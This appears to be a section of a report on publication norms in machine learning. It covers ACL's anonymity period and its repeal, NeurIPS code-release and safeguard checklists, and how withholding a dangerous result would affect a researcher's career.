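Reviewers judge a paper's originality against earlier work, so each conference must decide which preprints count as earlier. ACL treats any paper that appeared less than three months before the submission deadline as contemporaneous, whether or not it has passed peer review. Authors do not have to run new experiments to compare their results with such a paper, but ACL expects them to cite and discuss it as far as they can, and to credit any work that influenced them. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR set their own rules.

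If a team submits a paper to an ACL conference on 15 October, reviewers should treat a similar preprint that a rival posted on 1 August as contemporaneous. If the rival posted it on 1 June, reviewers can mark the team down for leaving out a comparison, and may decide that the team's paper adds little. The rule is much like the grace period that some journals give to scooped authors. It protects the team's chance of acceptance but not its priority, since anyone can still see that the rival's date is earlier.

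A three-month window fully covers some short delays. If a team finishes a paper two months before the deadline and holds it until then, any rival preprint that appears in the meantime falls inside the window. But a team that holds its paper for six months is not protected against a rival preprint that appears in the first three.

ACL's policy asks reviewers not to penalise authors who miss a recent preprint, but reviewers may not follow it closely. One researcher complained in a 2025 survey that "reviewers expect authors to comment on every new paper on arXiv". In 2017, before the policy took effect, 14 percent of the reviewers who answered a survey by Foster and colleagues said they penalised papers for not citing a very relevant preprint, and 20 percent said they did so for not comparing results with it.

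### The ACL anonymity period as a test of enforced delay

From 2018 to early 2024, ACL barred authors from posting a preprint under their own names during an anonymity period. The period began a month before each conference deadline and ended when the authors received a decision or withdrew the paper. ACL wanted to stop reviewers from learning who had written a paper and favouring famous researchers or universities.

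The wait typically lasted several months. ACL (2023) planned to take submissions for its North American conference, NAACL, by 15 December 2023 and announce decisions on 15 March 2024, which implied a four-month anonymity period. If rivals would publish the same result at an average rate of one every ten months, the chance of being scooped in those four months is about 33 percent. If being scooped reduces citations by as much as was measured in structural biology, the expected loss is about 7 percent of citations. At one rival every 50 months, the expected loss is less than 2 percent.

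ACL's anonymity rule applied only to authors who submitted to its conferences and journal. A rival who planned to send the same result to NeurIPS could post a preprint at any time, so an ACL author could lose priority by obeying the rule. A rejected author who resubmitted to another ACL conference had to observe a second anonymity period.

Authors could avoid the wait by posting a named preprint before the anonymity period began, provided they did not update or advertise it after that. A graduate student at a leading institution later pointed out that this was easier for well-resourced teams, because they could more often finish a month early. The rules also allowed anonymous preprints, which could have given a result a public date without revealing its authors. But arXiv does not accept anonymous papers, and few other sites did. In the 2017 survey, 55 percent of respondents wanted ACL to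 lobby preprint servers to accept them.

Researchers did not oppose delay at first. Foster and colleagues asked what respondents would do if ACL banned preprints before acceptance, a stricter rule than the one ACL adopted. About 87 percent said they would probably still submit, and fewer than 5 percent said they would probably stop. Nearly two thirds thought anonymous review was more important than being able to post preprints, while 9 percent thought the opposite. The ban was hypothetical, however, and more than half of the respondents seldom or never posted preprints at the time, so most had little to give up.

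By 2023 the field was moving faster and ACL's anonymity period rule had more critics. *The Double Bind* (Pranav, Storks and Lauscher, 2026) reports that these critics argued the rule especially hurt early-career researchers, who could not promote their work when they needed to and might see similar work appear while their own had to stay offline. In its *Survey on Anonymity Period Policy* (2023), ACL asked members whether authors should be free to post and discuss preprints at any time.

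In a letter reproduced in ACL's *2024Q1 Reports* (2024), members of ACL's ethics committee warned that people who chose to answer the survey might differ from those who did not. They urged the organisers to consult groups that a change would disproportionately affect. ACL (2024) nevertheless adopted its working group's recommendations on 12 January 2024 and ended the anonymity period for later deadlines.

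ACL is unusual in giving authors career credit for delaying a preprint. A 2023 report by Anna Rogers and colleagues, cited by Pranav and colleagues, had found that reviewers disproportionately recommended papers with preprints for best paper awards. ACL therefore created extra awards for papers that stay anonymous to the public throughout review, to make up for what it calls a "publicity deficit". The winners receive the same title as other award winners. Roughly two or three in every hundred accepted papers that stayed anonymous receive one of these awards, so they do little to compensate most authors for a lost priority date.

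The ACL research community was able to enforce a delay of a few months for about six years, and it gave up the rule partly because of worries about credit. It is less clear how researchers would react to a delay meant to prevent harm. They might accept a longer one because the purpose is more serious. But ACL's rule applied to every paper and had a fixed end, which makes it easier to accept than a delay that singles out one team's result.

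### What authors did after the repeal

Pranav and colleagues examined 46,923 papers published at ACL conferences and related meetings from 2019 to 2025 and searched arXiv for an earlier version of each. They counted a preprint as present during review if its authors had posted it before the submission deadline. The share rose from 19.9 percent in 2023 to 39.3 percent in 2024 and 47.8 percent in 2025.

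Posting was already growing under the old rule. In 2019 the share was below 8 percent both at the 50 institutions with the most papers and at those ranked below 250th, which suggests an average rise of about three percentage points a year through 2023. The 19-point jump in 2024 was much larger, so the repeal probably caused most of it. However, Pranav and colleagues had no comparison group, such as papers at a conference whose rules stayed the same. Competition in language research may also have increased over the same period.

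Their measure leaves out preprints posted after the deadline but before a decision, so reviewers could probably find a larger share of papers online than it counts. It also doesn't show how much sooner the typical paper became public. If an author posted a paper in December under the new rule instead of in March under the old one, the paper would change category even though it appeared only three months earlier.

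About half of the papers still had no preprint by the deadline in 2025, so fear of being scooped did not lead everyone to post as soon as the rules allowed. Some authors may have finished too late to post, and others may have wanted to protect anonymous review, the most popular reason for waiting in the 2017 survey.

The most prolific institutions used the new freedom most. By 2025, 52.2 percent of papers from the top 50 had a preprint before the deadline, compared with 35.8 percent from institutions ranked below 250th. In 2019 there was almost no gap. Pranav and colleagues did not break the figures down by career stage, so they cannot show whether the repeal benefited early-career researchers, whose complaints helped end the rule.

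Pranav and colleagues also surveyed 75 researchers in late 2025, about half of them graduate students. About half of the respondents chose an answer saying they liked being able to share work sooner "(and not get scooped)", and nearly 60 percent said that everything was moving too fast. Some must have held both views, as competitors might if each would prefer a slower pace. Three quarters agreed that early preprints help authors at well-resourced institutions more than others, and 40 percent felt that other people's preprints drew more attention than their own published papers.

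In interviews, an early-career academic said of the anonymity period, "This policy slowed down the progress of junior researchers". A mid-career academic preferred slower science to "optimizing for flag planting". The sample was small, and 59 percent of respondents belonged to groups for underrepresented researchers, so the results may not hold for the field as a whole.

### Whether early posting helps a paper get accepted

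If reviewers favour papers they have already seen online, an author who waits to post has a lower chance of acceptance as well as a later priority date. Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested whether early posting affects acceptance using ICLR submissions from 2018 to 2022, because ICLR reveals which papers it rejected. They took 1,486 papers posted before the reviewing deadline and paired each with a paper that had not been posted early but was similar in 18 respects, including year, topic, length, and the authors' citations and institutions.

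Early posting was associated with a chance of acceptance about 10 percentage points higher, but the early papers also received about twice as many citations over three years as the papers paired with them, which suggests that they were better to begin with. Authors may post their strongest work early because they are proud of it or think it worth protecting.

Elazar and colleagues used citations to correct for this difference. They counted citations from the day each paper first became public, so that early papers would not gain from a head start, and assumed that posting early does not itself attract citations over that period. Under this assumption, if early papers are more likely than others to become highly cited, that gap reflects their quality. Subtracting it from the gap in acceptance leaves the effect of posting early. For example, if early papers were 10 points more likely to be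 accepted and 7 points more likely to become highly cited, posting early would account for 3 points of the acceptance gap.

They repeated the calculation with nine definitions of a highly cited paper. The estimated effect was below 4 points in seven of them, and in four it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Under the two strictest definitions based on three years of citations, the estimates were −2.6 and +2.2 points, neither statistically significant.

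The assumption about citations may not hold. If a preprint wins citations by claiming an idea first, as flag planters hope, the method subtracts too much and underestimates the effect on acceptance. Elazar and colleagues doubt that flag planting is common enough to matter, but they acknowledge that nobody can test the assumption with their data, and they call for a randomised trial.

Pranav and colleagues analysed 1,923 reviews of more recent papers, accepted between late 2023 and mid-2025, but did not adjust for quality in this way. Among papers from the top 50 institutions, those with a preprint averaged 3.25 out of 5, compared with 3.05 for those without. Papers from these institutions averaged 3.47 when reviewers said they knew who the authors were, compared with 3.21 when they did not. Differences at other institutions were not statistically significant.

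Pranav and colleagues conclude that early posting and recognition help elite institutions most. Their evidence supports this better for recognition than for preprints, since the score gap between papers with and without preprints was slightly larger for the middle group of institutions than for the elite group (3.32 against 3.08). The middle group's gap was not statistically significant, but this may be only because it had fewer reviews. The study included only accepted papers so that all had met the same standard, but accepted papers still vary in quality, and authors may post their best ones early. Reviewers who recognise an author may also know the topic better and appreciate the work more.

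The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Elazar and colleagues estimated the chance of acceptance at a machine learning conference, while Pranav and colleagues compared scores among papers that language conferences had already accepted. Elazar and colleagues found no significant difference between groups of authors, but their estimates for separate groups were too imprecise to rule one out. In one analysis, before adjusting for quality, they estimated an effect of 2 points for the ten leading institutions and 12 points for the rest.

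According to the better-controlled evidence, a team that waits for a decision before posting its paper online lowers its chance of acceptance by at most a few percentage points. The stronger reasons to post early are to establish a priority date and to let others use and cite the work.

### Tighter rules at arXiv

Researchers depend on arXiv to post quickly, and it has become stricter as submissions have grown. Physics Today reported in January 2026 that arXiv received an average of roughly 24,000 submissions a month across all subjects, and that the number was rising, partly because of papers written by AI. Since 11 February 2026, arXiv has required a full English version of every paper, partly so that moderators can read the papers they approve. This affects few authors, since only about 1 percent of submissions were in other languages.

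An arXiv penalty for careless use of AI could damage an author's claims to priority. 404 Media reported that arXiv would ban authors for a year if a submission contained indisputable evidence that they had not checked text produced by a language model. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, gave invented references and leftover remarks from the model as examples. After the ban, an author can post a paper to arXiv only once a reputable peer-reviewed venue has accepted it.

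A machine learning researcher under that restriction would have to wait for a conference decision before posting, which would take about twenty weeks for NeurIPS 2026. That is longer than the wait ACL used to impose, and it would continue after a rejection. The penalty therefore gives authors who rush to claim priority a strong reason to check their references first. It does little to discourage hurried papers with clean text but weak experiments, because moderators cannot spot weak experiments in 30 seconds.

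Conferences are also trying to limit the number of submissions. ACL Rolling Review (2026), which handles reviewing for most ACL conferences, planned to cap each author at 20 submissions per cycle, with no more than five as first author. This cap is high enough that most researchers could still submit everything they finish.

### Whether AI-assisted writing shortens races

The evidence so far concerns the number of papers rather than how fast researchers race to publish the same result. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 19,525 valid submissions to ICLR in 2026, nearly twice as many as in the five-year dataset that Elazar and colleagues used. Some of this growth may come from AI-assisted writing, but the field has also gained researchers and money. More papers also don't necessarily mean more rivals for each result, because researchers may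 be spreading out over more topics.

Liu and colleagues use a mathematical model to show how peer review could enter a self-sustaining cycle. When authors can produce acceptable-looking papers with little effort, reviewers have more to read and check each paper less carefully, which makes producing such papers even more rewarding. The numerical examples use invented inputs, and the model does not cover who publishes first.

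To show that AI shortens races for priority, someone would need to find pairs of teams that reached the same result independently. They would then need to measure whether the time between the two teams' preprints has shrunk since AI writing tools became common, which can't be determined from submission counts.

A tool that helps only with writing would probably have little effect on races for priority. If a six-month project includes three weeks of writing, a tool that halves the writing time saves about ten days. If competing teams both use it, they save similar amounts of time and usually finish in the same order. Ten days can still determine whether a team meets a conference deadline, and the saving matters more to researchers who find it hard to write in English.

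AI that also designs and runs experiments could shorten races much more. Liu and colleagues describe a 2025 evaluation in which Joeran Beel and colleagues tested an early system called the AI Scientist. Five of its twelve proposed experiments failed because of coding errors, and four of the seven resulting papers contained wrong or invented numbers. Newer systems may be far more reliable.

If AI does speed up rivals, delaying a paper will lose more citations and keep the result from the public for less time. Suppose AI doubles the rate at which other teams reach a result, from one every ten months to one every five. Using the structural biology penalty, the expected citation loss from a six-month delay would rise from about 9 percent to about 15 percent. The same delay would keep the result from the public for an average of three and a half months instead of four and a half.

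## Conference rules on releasing code, data and models

Researchers can claim priority with a paper alone, but conferences also ask authors about the code, data and any trained model behind it. A researcher who decides that a result is safe to publish may still think the model is too dangerous to release, and then has to explain to reviewers why they are withholding it.

### What conferences ask of ordinary papers

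NeurIPS rejects any main-track paper submitted without the conference's checklist. Authors answer each question "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and add a sentence or two of justification. Reviewers consider the answers, and NeurIPS publishes them with accepted papers. A "no" with a good reason is usually acceptable.

Under the NeurIPS (2026) main-track handbook, releasing code and data is encouraged but optional. Reviewers cannot reject a paper simply because it lacks code, unless the code is central to the contribution, as with a new open-source benchmark. Authors can also upload code for reviewers alone, who must keep it confidential. NeurIPS expects authors to provide public links after their paper is accepted.

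NeurIPS is stricter about whether other researchers could reproduce the results. It warns that if a paper includes experiments, answering "no" when asked whether the results are reproducible "will not be perceived well by the reviewers". A clear description is enough for a new algorithm, but for a new model, others need either access to it or a way to rebuild it, such as instructions for constructing the training data. Authors can limit access, for instance to registered users.

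NeurIPS also asks authors to point out any direct path from their work to harmful uses. Authors who release a model or dataset with a high risk of misuse should describe their safeguards, such as usage guidelines, access restrictions or safety filters. NeurIPS concedes that effective safeguards are hard to provide and asks authors to make an honest attempt. Authors who expose a security flaw should follow the system owner's disclosure procedure, which often means waiting for a fix before publishing.

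NeurIPS reviewers can flag a paper for ethics review. Ethics reviewers cannot reject it, but in extreme cases the programme chairs can, however good the science. NeurIPS also tells reviewers to reward authors who are open about potential harms.

Other conferences have similar but less detailed lists. ICML introduced a checklist in 2023 covering code, data, hardware and experimental setup (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026, *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*). ICLR added an optional reproducibility statement covering code and data in 2022. A checklist can include questions about code without making its release compulsory, as the NeurIPS checklist does. ICML deals with misuse through a separate impact statement, and ICLR through a code of ethics. ACL's conferences use a "Responsible NLP" checklist, in which authors discuss the risks of their work and the intended use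 of any artefacts they create.

### Dataset and benchmark papers

The rules are much stricter when the artefact is the contribution. NeurIPS has a separate Evaluations & Datasets track for datasets, benchmarks and studies of how to test AI systems. If the main contribution is meant for others to run, such as a benchmark suite or a data generator, NeurIPS (2026) requires authors to release the code when they submit. An analysis or audit doesn't need to include code if the paper gives enough detail for reviewers to assess it. Reviewers must be able to open any dataset or code without asking the authors for access, and NeurIPS can reject a paper without review if this isn't possible.

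Authors in this track had to submit data and code in final form with the paper, because NeurIPS does not treat them as supplementary material there. The hosting site partly determines when the data become public. Authors who use Kaggle or Harvard Dataverse can give reviewers a private link, but NeurIPS requires datasets on Hugging Face or OpenML to be public at submission. Data posted there are therefore public twenty weeks before the decision, and the authors cannot take them back if the paper is rejected.

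NeurIPS requires the datasets in accepted papers to be public by the deadline for the final version, and may remove a paper from the proceedings if they aren't. It also lists gated access, in which the owner approves each user, as a feature to compare when choosing a host. Gated access is hard to reconcile with the requirement that data be public, so an author who wants to vet users should settle this with the track chairs before submitting.

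Strict release rules are reasonable for most benchmark papers, because a benchmark that nobody else can run is of little use. The rules are awkward for a researcher whose benchmark contains dangerous material, such as detailed questions about making a pathogen. That researcher could keep the questions private and publish an analysis of how current models perform, but would lose the citations that a widely used benchmark attracts.

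### How much authors share

Coakley and colleagues studied 56,800 papers published from 2014 to 2024 at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and two broader AI conferences, AAAI and IJCAI. They used a language model to check whether each experimental paper provided seven things that help others reproduce the work, including code, data and a description of the hardware. The model correctly judged whether code was provided for 93 percent of the 160 papers that they also labelled by hand.

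Coakley and colleagues found that the share of experimental papers with open code rose from 13 percent in 2014 to 69 percent in 2024, while the share with both open code and open data rose from 11 to 64 percent. They did not test whether the code was complete or still worked, so the share with usable code is probably lower.

Sharing was already growing before conferences introduced checklists, and the study found no evidence that checklists sped it up. At NeurIPS, the share of papers with code grew by 5.0 percentage points a year before the 2019 checklist and 4.9 points a year afterwards. Across seven items at five conferences, only 15 of the 35 trends became steeper. The clearest exception was hardware. The share of NeurIPS papers describing it grew by 0.8 points a year before the checklist and 11.7 points a year afterwards. A reminder may be enough for hardware because researchers can describe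 it in a sentence and lose nothing, while releasing code takes more work and helps competitors.

This comparison of growth rates would miss a single jump in the year a conference introduced a checklist, and growth has to slow once nearly everyone shares code. But the results suggest that authors share code mainly because their colleagues do and expect it of others. Withholding code was normal in 2014, when 87 percent of authors did it, but by 2024 only 31 percent of papers came without code.

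### What happened to industry papers

Coakley and colleagues counted a paper as industry-affiliated if at least one author worked for a company. Over the whole period, industry papers led in 200 of 378 comparisons and academic papers in 177, a difference that could be due to chance. Academic papers led on more of the seven items until 2017, and industry papers did from 2018. But in 2024, academic papers still shared code more often at all five conferences, while industry papers more often explained how they had split their data for training and testing.

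The share of papers with an industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then fell noticeably. Coakley and colleagues suggest that companies may have become more reluctant to publish work close to their products. The industry papers that remain may be essentially academic research, with code that no longer gives the company a competitive advantage.

If so, industry papers could look more open while companies became more secretive. Suppose a company publishes 100 papers a year and shares code for 50 of them. If it stops publishing 40 of the papers without code, its sharing rate rises from 50 to 83 percent, even though it shares no more code than before.

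By itself, the falling industry share is weak evidence of withholding, because university research may have grown faster than industry research. The five conferences published 6,616 papers in 2021 and 12,026 in 2024, so the industry share could have fallen by almost half without any drop in the number of industry papers.

### Whether sharing code helps a paper get accepted

In *What Drives Paper Acceptance?*, Jung, Pyeon and colleagues (2025) examined 28,086 ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025. ICLR accepted 44.0 percent of papers that came with code, data or other supplementary material, compared with 32.5 percent of those without. Jung and colleagues call these resources a "decisive trust signal for reviewers" but acknowledge that their results are correlational.

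They also report that the odds of acceptance were 1.626 times as high for papers with such material. The raw acceptance rates give exactly this odds ratio, so the figure does not appear to be adjusted for paper quality or anything else. Stronger teams may have more time to tidy their code, and authors may be more willing to share it when they are confident in the work, just as they may post their best preprints early.

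The year of submission could also explain some of the gap. In these data, ICLR accepted 33 percent of papers in 2021 and 43 percent in 2025. If more authors shared code in the later years, papers with code would have a higher acceptance rate overall even if reviewers ignored the code. The category is also broad, since supplementary material need not include code.

If sharing code improves a paper's chances, the reason may be that reviewers trust results more when they can check them. This would still put authors who withhold code at a disadvantage, but it would not show that reviewers punish them for withholding it. To test whether they do, researchers could give reviewers the same paper with different explanations for the missing code, such as safety, commercial secrecy or lack of time.

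### An example: a model that writes scam emails

Suppose a team has trained a language model to write personalised scam emails and wants to present the model at NeurIPS as its main contribution. The table shows how the team could answer the three most relevant checklist questions in the main track.

| Choice | Can others reproduce the results? | Are code and data open? | Are there safeguards for release? |
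|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the team sets usage rules or adds filters |
| Gated access | Yes, if other researchers can apply | No, with a reason | Yes |
| Paper only | Yes, if the paper explains how to rebuild the model | No, with a reason | Probably not applicable, because the team releases no model |

**Full release** gets the team the most users and citations. NeurIPS counts usage guidelines as a safeguard, so a licence that forbids fraud might satisfy reviewers, although a criminal could download the model and ignore the licence. If the team added no safeguards, a reviewer could flag the paper for ethics review.

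Gated access fits the rules best. The team could run the model on its own server and let approved researchers test it without receiving a copy. It could also widen access later, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. But someone would have to vet applicants and keep the server running, perhaps for years after the student who built it had left. The team would also have to give reviewers access without revealing its identity.

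If the team publishes only the paper, it can easily justify keeping the code and the model private. The method is much harder to withhold, because the team also has to show that others could reproduce the results. Instructions good enough for an honest researcher to rebuild the model would also help a skilled criminal. If the team leaves them out, it has to answer "no" to the question about which NeurIPS warns authors most plainly.

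If the main contribution were a dataset of scam emails and the team submitted it to the Evaluations & Datasets track, the team would have to make the emails public by the final deadline or risk losing its place in the proceedings.

### Who has to justify the decision

The main argument for openness is that it lets other people check a claim. Coakley and colleagues cite a replication study by Odd Erik Gundersen and colleagues, who reproduced six of seven papers that shared both code and data, but only five of fifteen that shared data alone. Using these rates, Coakley and colleagues estimate that 64 percent of the experimental papers published in 2024 could be reproduced, up from 28 percent in 2014. Twenty-two papers are far too few to make these estimates precise, but code helps because it often contains details missing from the paper.

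Coakley and colleagues argue that sharing should be the default and that authors who cannot share should have to say why. They also argue that if a paper describes its method in enough detail to reproduce, releasing the code reveals no further company secrets. That may be true for rival companies with skilled engineers, but releasing code can still make misuse easier, because it lets people use a method they could not have built from a description.

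When sharing is the default, an author who withholds something has to persuade reviewers that the danger is real. This can be hard to do safely because NeurIPS publishes the justification with the paper, and criminals could learn from a detailed one what the model is good for. An author who releases ordinary code does not have to show that it is harmless. NeurIPS asks authors who release high-risk models to describe their safeguards, but authors are the first to judge whether their model is high-risk, and those who want citations have a reason to decide that it isn't.

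## Publication records in hiring, admissions and promotion

How much withholding a result harms a researcher's career depends on how universities and companies judge applicants for PhD places, jobs and tenure (a permanent post that North American universities grant after several years of probation). They state some of their criteria, but in practice applicants may need more or fewer papers than those criteria suggest.

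### What selectors ask for

Written criteria often set no minimum number of papers. Carnegie Mellon University tells applicants to a neuroscience PhD that it has no grade cut-off and also considers their earlier university, their courses and any "research experience and/or publications". St. John Fisher University, in its *Criteria for Tenure Evaluation*, rejects purely numerical thresholds but says that dissemination after peer review is often the best sign of quality. UC Santa Cruz, in *CAP's Best Practices for Personnel Reviews in Text-Based Disciplines*, makes peer review the basis for judging scholars in the humanities and social sciences. None of this guidance is specific to machine learning, but under rules like the last two, a candidate would struggle to get credit for work that no outside reviewer had seen.

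According to Inside Higher Ed's *Essay calls for reform of tenure and promotion system* (2014), a candidate typically submits a personal narrative, the acceptance rates and impact factors of the places where they published, a list and count of their citations, and details of their grants. The candidate could mention a secret result only in the narrative, and without giving its details.

Amato, Daescu and colleagues (2025) advise universities in *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers*, written on behalf of the Computing Research Association (CRA), which represents nearly 300 North American departments, laboratories and companies. They rate papers at peer-reviewed conferences as equal or preferable to journal articles, and want committees to consider software, datasets, benchmarks and patents too. Almost all of these are also public, so considering them does little to help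 someone with a secret result. They also note that students in some areas publish two or three papers during a whole PhD, while those in others may publish several a year. Withholding one paper could remove half of one student's record but a small fraction of another's.

*The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) reports that companies advertising for research scientists often list publications as a preferred qualification. An applicant without papers can still get the job, depending on who else applies.

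Universities also publicize where their new staff have published. The New Jersey Institute of Technology (NJIT) introduced six new assistant professors for 2025–2026 partly by naming venues such as AAAI and ICML. When four recent hires had papers at NeurIPS 2025, NJIT called it a notable achievement for their department and quoted the conference's acceptance rate. These announcements show that a department shares the credit for its staff's papers and so has a reason to hire people who will publish more, although the announcements are not themselves hiring criteria.

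### Rankings that count papers

Some rankings turn this shared credit into a score. *ICLR Points* (Luo, 2025) explains that CSRankings, a widely used ranking of computer science departments, counts papers by professors at a fixed list of conferences that includes NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. CSRankings divides each paper equally among its authors, so a professor who writes with three students earns the department a quarter of a paper. It then adds one to the department's total in each area and takes the geometric mean across areas. If there were only two areas, a department with 10 papers in each would score √(11 × 11) = 11, while one with 50 papers in the first and none in the second would score √(51 × 1), or about 7.

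A department that wants to climb the ranking therefore gains from hiring people who publish at the listed conferences, especially in areas where the department has few papers. Luo did not test whether departments hire this way. Neither secret results nor public papers at unlisted conferences add to the score. One job candidate in Luo's data had several papers at COLT, a learning theory conference that CSRankings leaves out.

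The China Computer Federation sorts conferences and journals into classes A, B and C, and puts NeurIPS and ICML in class A. A university that uses such a list in its hiring or graduation rules can give credit for a paper without anyone reading it.

### What successful candidates had published

Applicants may overestimate how many papers they need for a PhD place. In astronomy, the American Astronomical Society's task force on graduate admissions (AAS, 2025) found that 83 percent of the programmes that replied said most of their admitted students had no refereed paper, even as a co-author. In its survey of applicants, 93 percent had won a place somewhere, though only 27 percent had a first-author paper. The task force contrasts these results with applicants' growing belief that they need a first-author paper. Machine learning programmes may expect more, because a student in that field can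 finish a conference paper in months and more applicants probably have one.

Candidates for faculty jobs have much longer records. Luo examined the records of 57 PhD students and postdocs (researchers in temporary posts after a PhD) who gave job talks at a leading computer science department in 2024–2025. Because papers take more work in some areas than others, he measured the records in "ICLR points", where one point is the average effort behind a paper at a top machine learning conference. He estimated this effort by dividing the number of professors in an area by the number of papers published in it. An operating systems paper is worth 4.3 points.

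The candidates' first-author papers were worth about 7.5 points on average, the equivalent of seven or eight machine learning papers. Candidates in computer systems averaged more than those in AI, so the typical AI candidate probably had fewer than 7.5 points. Luo's sample included only applicants who had won interviews, so his figures show the publication records a candidate competes against, but not how much each extra paper helps.

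Competition for these jobs may be pushing publication records higher. *Hiring and Promotion Guidance for Computing Researchers* (Amato, Daescu and colleagues, 2025) reports that 33 percent of new assistant professors in 2024 had completed a postdoc, up from 15 percent in 2018, and attributes the change partly to a shortage of faculty positions. A postdoc also gives candidates more time to publish. The University of Chicago reported that many top computer science departments froze hiring or changed their priorities partway through the 2024–2025 season.

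Researchers in all fields have been publishing more for decades. According to *Over-Optimization of Academic Publishing Metrics* (2018), researchers who started their careers in 1950 published an average of 1.55 papers in their first ten years, compared with 4.05 for those who started in 2000. Teams also grew over this period, so a longer publication list does not necessarily mean each person did more work.

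Miserocchi and colleagues linked the papers of 150,000 computer science researchers to their online job histories. Three years after graduating, 5 percent of PhD graduates from the class of 2005 worked at Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft or IBM, compared with 11 percent from the class of 2020. The share in tenure-track posts fell from 26 to 15 percent between the same two classes. Each AI paper that a PhD student had published was associated with a 0.7-percentage-point higher chance of a first job at one of the six companies, an increase of about 9 percent relative to the average.

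Publishing AI papers was linked to a higher chance of a job as a research scientist but a lower chance of a first job as an engineer. Companies may care less about an engineer's papers because they can test the engineer's code directly, or people who publish may prefer research jobs. PhD graduates with more AI papers were also less likely to go into tenure-track posts, but they had more offers from companies to choose from, so this doesn't show that universities ignored their papers.

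### What one acceptance is worth

People who publish may be better researchers whom employers would have hired anyway. To separate the effect of a paper from the ability of its author, Miserocchi and colleagues studied about 18,000 people who first submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2020. They compared accepted authors with rejected ones, giving more weight to rejected authors who resembled the accepted ones in review scores, education and job history.

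Acceptance increased the chance of moving to one of the six companies by 2.9 percentage points one year after the conference, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points over the following two years. The effect was largest for students and postdocs, at 9.4 points after three years. In this group, the lasting gain in company jobs went mainly to men. Women were instead about 7 points more likely to hold a tenure-track post one to two years after the conference.

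The comparison is credible partly because acceptance involves so much luck. Miserocchi and colleagues cite a 2014 NeurIPS experiment in which a second committee would have rejected about 60 percent of the papers the first accepted. *Position* (2025), which calls for a conference track for critiques, gives examples of important papers that reviewers turned down. NeurIPS rejected the paper on knowledge distillation, now a standard way to train a small model from a large one, and ICLR at first rejected the paper on Adam, a widely used training method.

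The adjustment was imperfect, since accepted papers still had average review scores 0.38 points higher on a ten-point scale. The study is a working paper and has not been peer reviewed. Its job histories end in 2023, and its list of top companies leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic.

ICLR posts rejected papers online too, so both groups in this comparison had made their work public. The study therefore measures the value of acceptance, not of disclosure. A researcher who never released the paper would lose both the benefit of acceptance and any benefit the rejected authors got from having a public paper, including the chance to submit it elsewhere. The career harm from permanent withholding is therefore probably larger than these estimates.

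Companies also seem to value papers as evidence of ability even when they don't want many more of them. Five years after moving, researchers who joined the six companies were publishing about 57 percent less than expected, based on the record of those who took tenure-track posts.

### Why committees count papers

Amato and colleagues argue that computer science has become so broad, and its researchers so productive, that some peers can no longer evaluate a colleague's whole body of work. They think this has encouraged committees to count papers instead.

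A hiring committee faces similar pressure to the overloaded reviewers in the model by Liu and colleagues. Suppose 300 people apply for one post, each lists eight papers, and reading one paper carefully takes two hours. Reading everything would take 4,800 hours, and reading two papers by each applicant would take 1,200. Reading two papers by each of 20 shortlisted candidates would take 80. The committee therefore has a strong reason to draw up the shortlist from CVs, which would not list a secret result.

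A conference's decision on a single paper is unreliable, but luck tends to even out over several papers, so several acceptances are better evidence than one. This gives committees another reason to count publications. Confidential work has not been through conference review, and often nobody on the committee evaluating a candidate is allowed to inspect it.

### How the cost changes over a career

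If a researcher discovers a cheap way to remove the safeguards from AI models and decides never to publish it, what she loses depends on the stage of her career.

When an undergraduate who has withheld her research applies for a PhD, her supervisor can write that she had an original idea, carried out the experiments and found something important, without explaining the method. Admissions committees value research experience and letters, so withholding the work may do little harm to her application. But if this is her only project and a rival has a NeurIPS paper, the committee has to compare a paper it can read with a result it knows about only from her supervisor's letter.

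A doctoral student who withholds a discovery might apply for faculty jobs with seven first-author papers instead of eight. That is a modest loss if the discovery is minor. If it is her best work, she also loses the obvious subject for her job talk and has to leave its details out of her research statement, and perhaps only one of her three referees knows about it. The loss is far worse if she has spent three years on the secret project, because she then has no papers from those years.

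A professor who withholds a discovery probably has enough other work by the time she is up for tenure to survive the loss of one paper. However, Amato and colleagues expect outside evaluators to have access to all of a candidate's scholarly work, and these evaluators could not assess the work she kept secret. A doctoral student who worked on the discovery with her would also lose the paper, perhaps just before entering the job market, so her decision can harm the student's career more than her own.

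### Reforms that favour fewer papers

Computer scientists have criticised counting publications for years. *Incentivizing Quality and Impact* (Friedman and Schneider, 2015) recommends judging applicants for faculty jobs on their best one or two publications, and candidates for tenure on their most important three to five, which could include software and other artefacts. The board of the Computing Research Association (CRA) adopted the memo after its committee interviewed more than 75 heads of academic and industrial units. The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA) similarly asks institutions to judge research on its own merits and not by the journal's impact factor.

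The CRA's advice reduces the career penalty for withholding an ordinary result. If a committee reads only a candidate's best two papers, the absence of her sixth-best makes no difference. But the advice can increase the penalty for withholding her best result, because she would have to replace half of what the committee reads with something weaker, rather than lose one paper out of eight in a simple count. Dangerous results are sometimes important ones, so a reform that relieves the general pressure to publish could increase that pressure where withholding matters most.

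It is also unclear how many committees follow the advice. Friedman and Schneider predicted that pressure for higher numbers would soon return. Ten years later, Amato and colleagues described an increase in counting and repeated the recommendation to put quality first.

Papers could lose value simply because there are so many of them. According to *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026), NeurIPS accepted fewer than 100 papers in 1987 and more than 5,000 in 2025. A single acceptance now distinguishes its author from fewer people. Selectors could respond by expecting more papers or by looking at other evidence, such as code or work trials. The evidence Amato and colleagues report suggests that universities have tended to expect more papers. Companies may have turned to other evidence since 2023, when the job histories collected by Miserocchi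 and colleagues end.

### Whether letters or private review can replace a paper

In the astronomy survey, AAS found that 97 percent of PhD programmes already considered recommendation letters important. Amato and colleagues recommend about three letters for hiring and four or five for promotion, and urge universities to accept some from researchers in companies and government laboratories. Those researchers may be the only people who have seen a candidate's confidential work.

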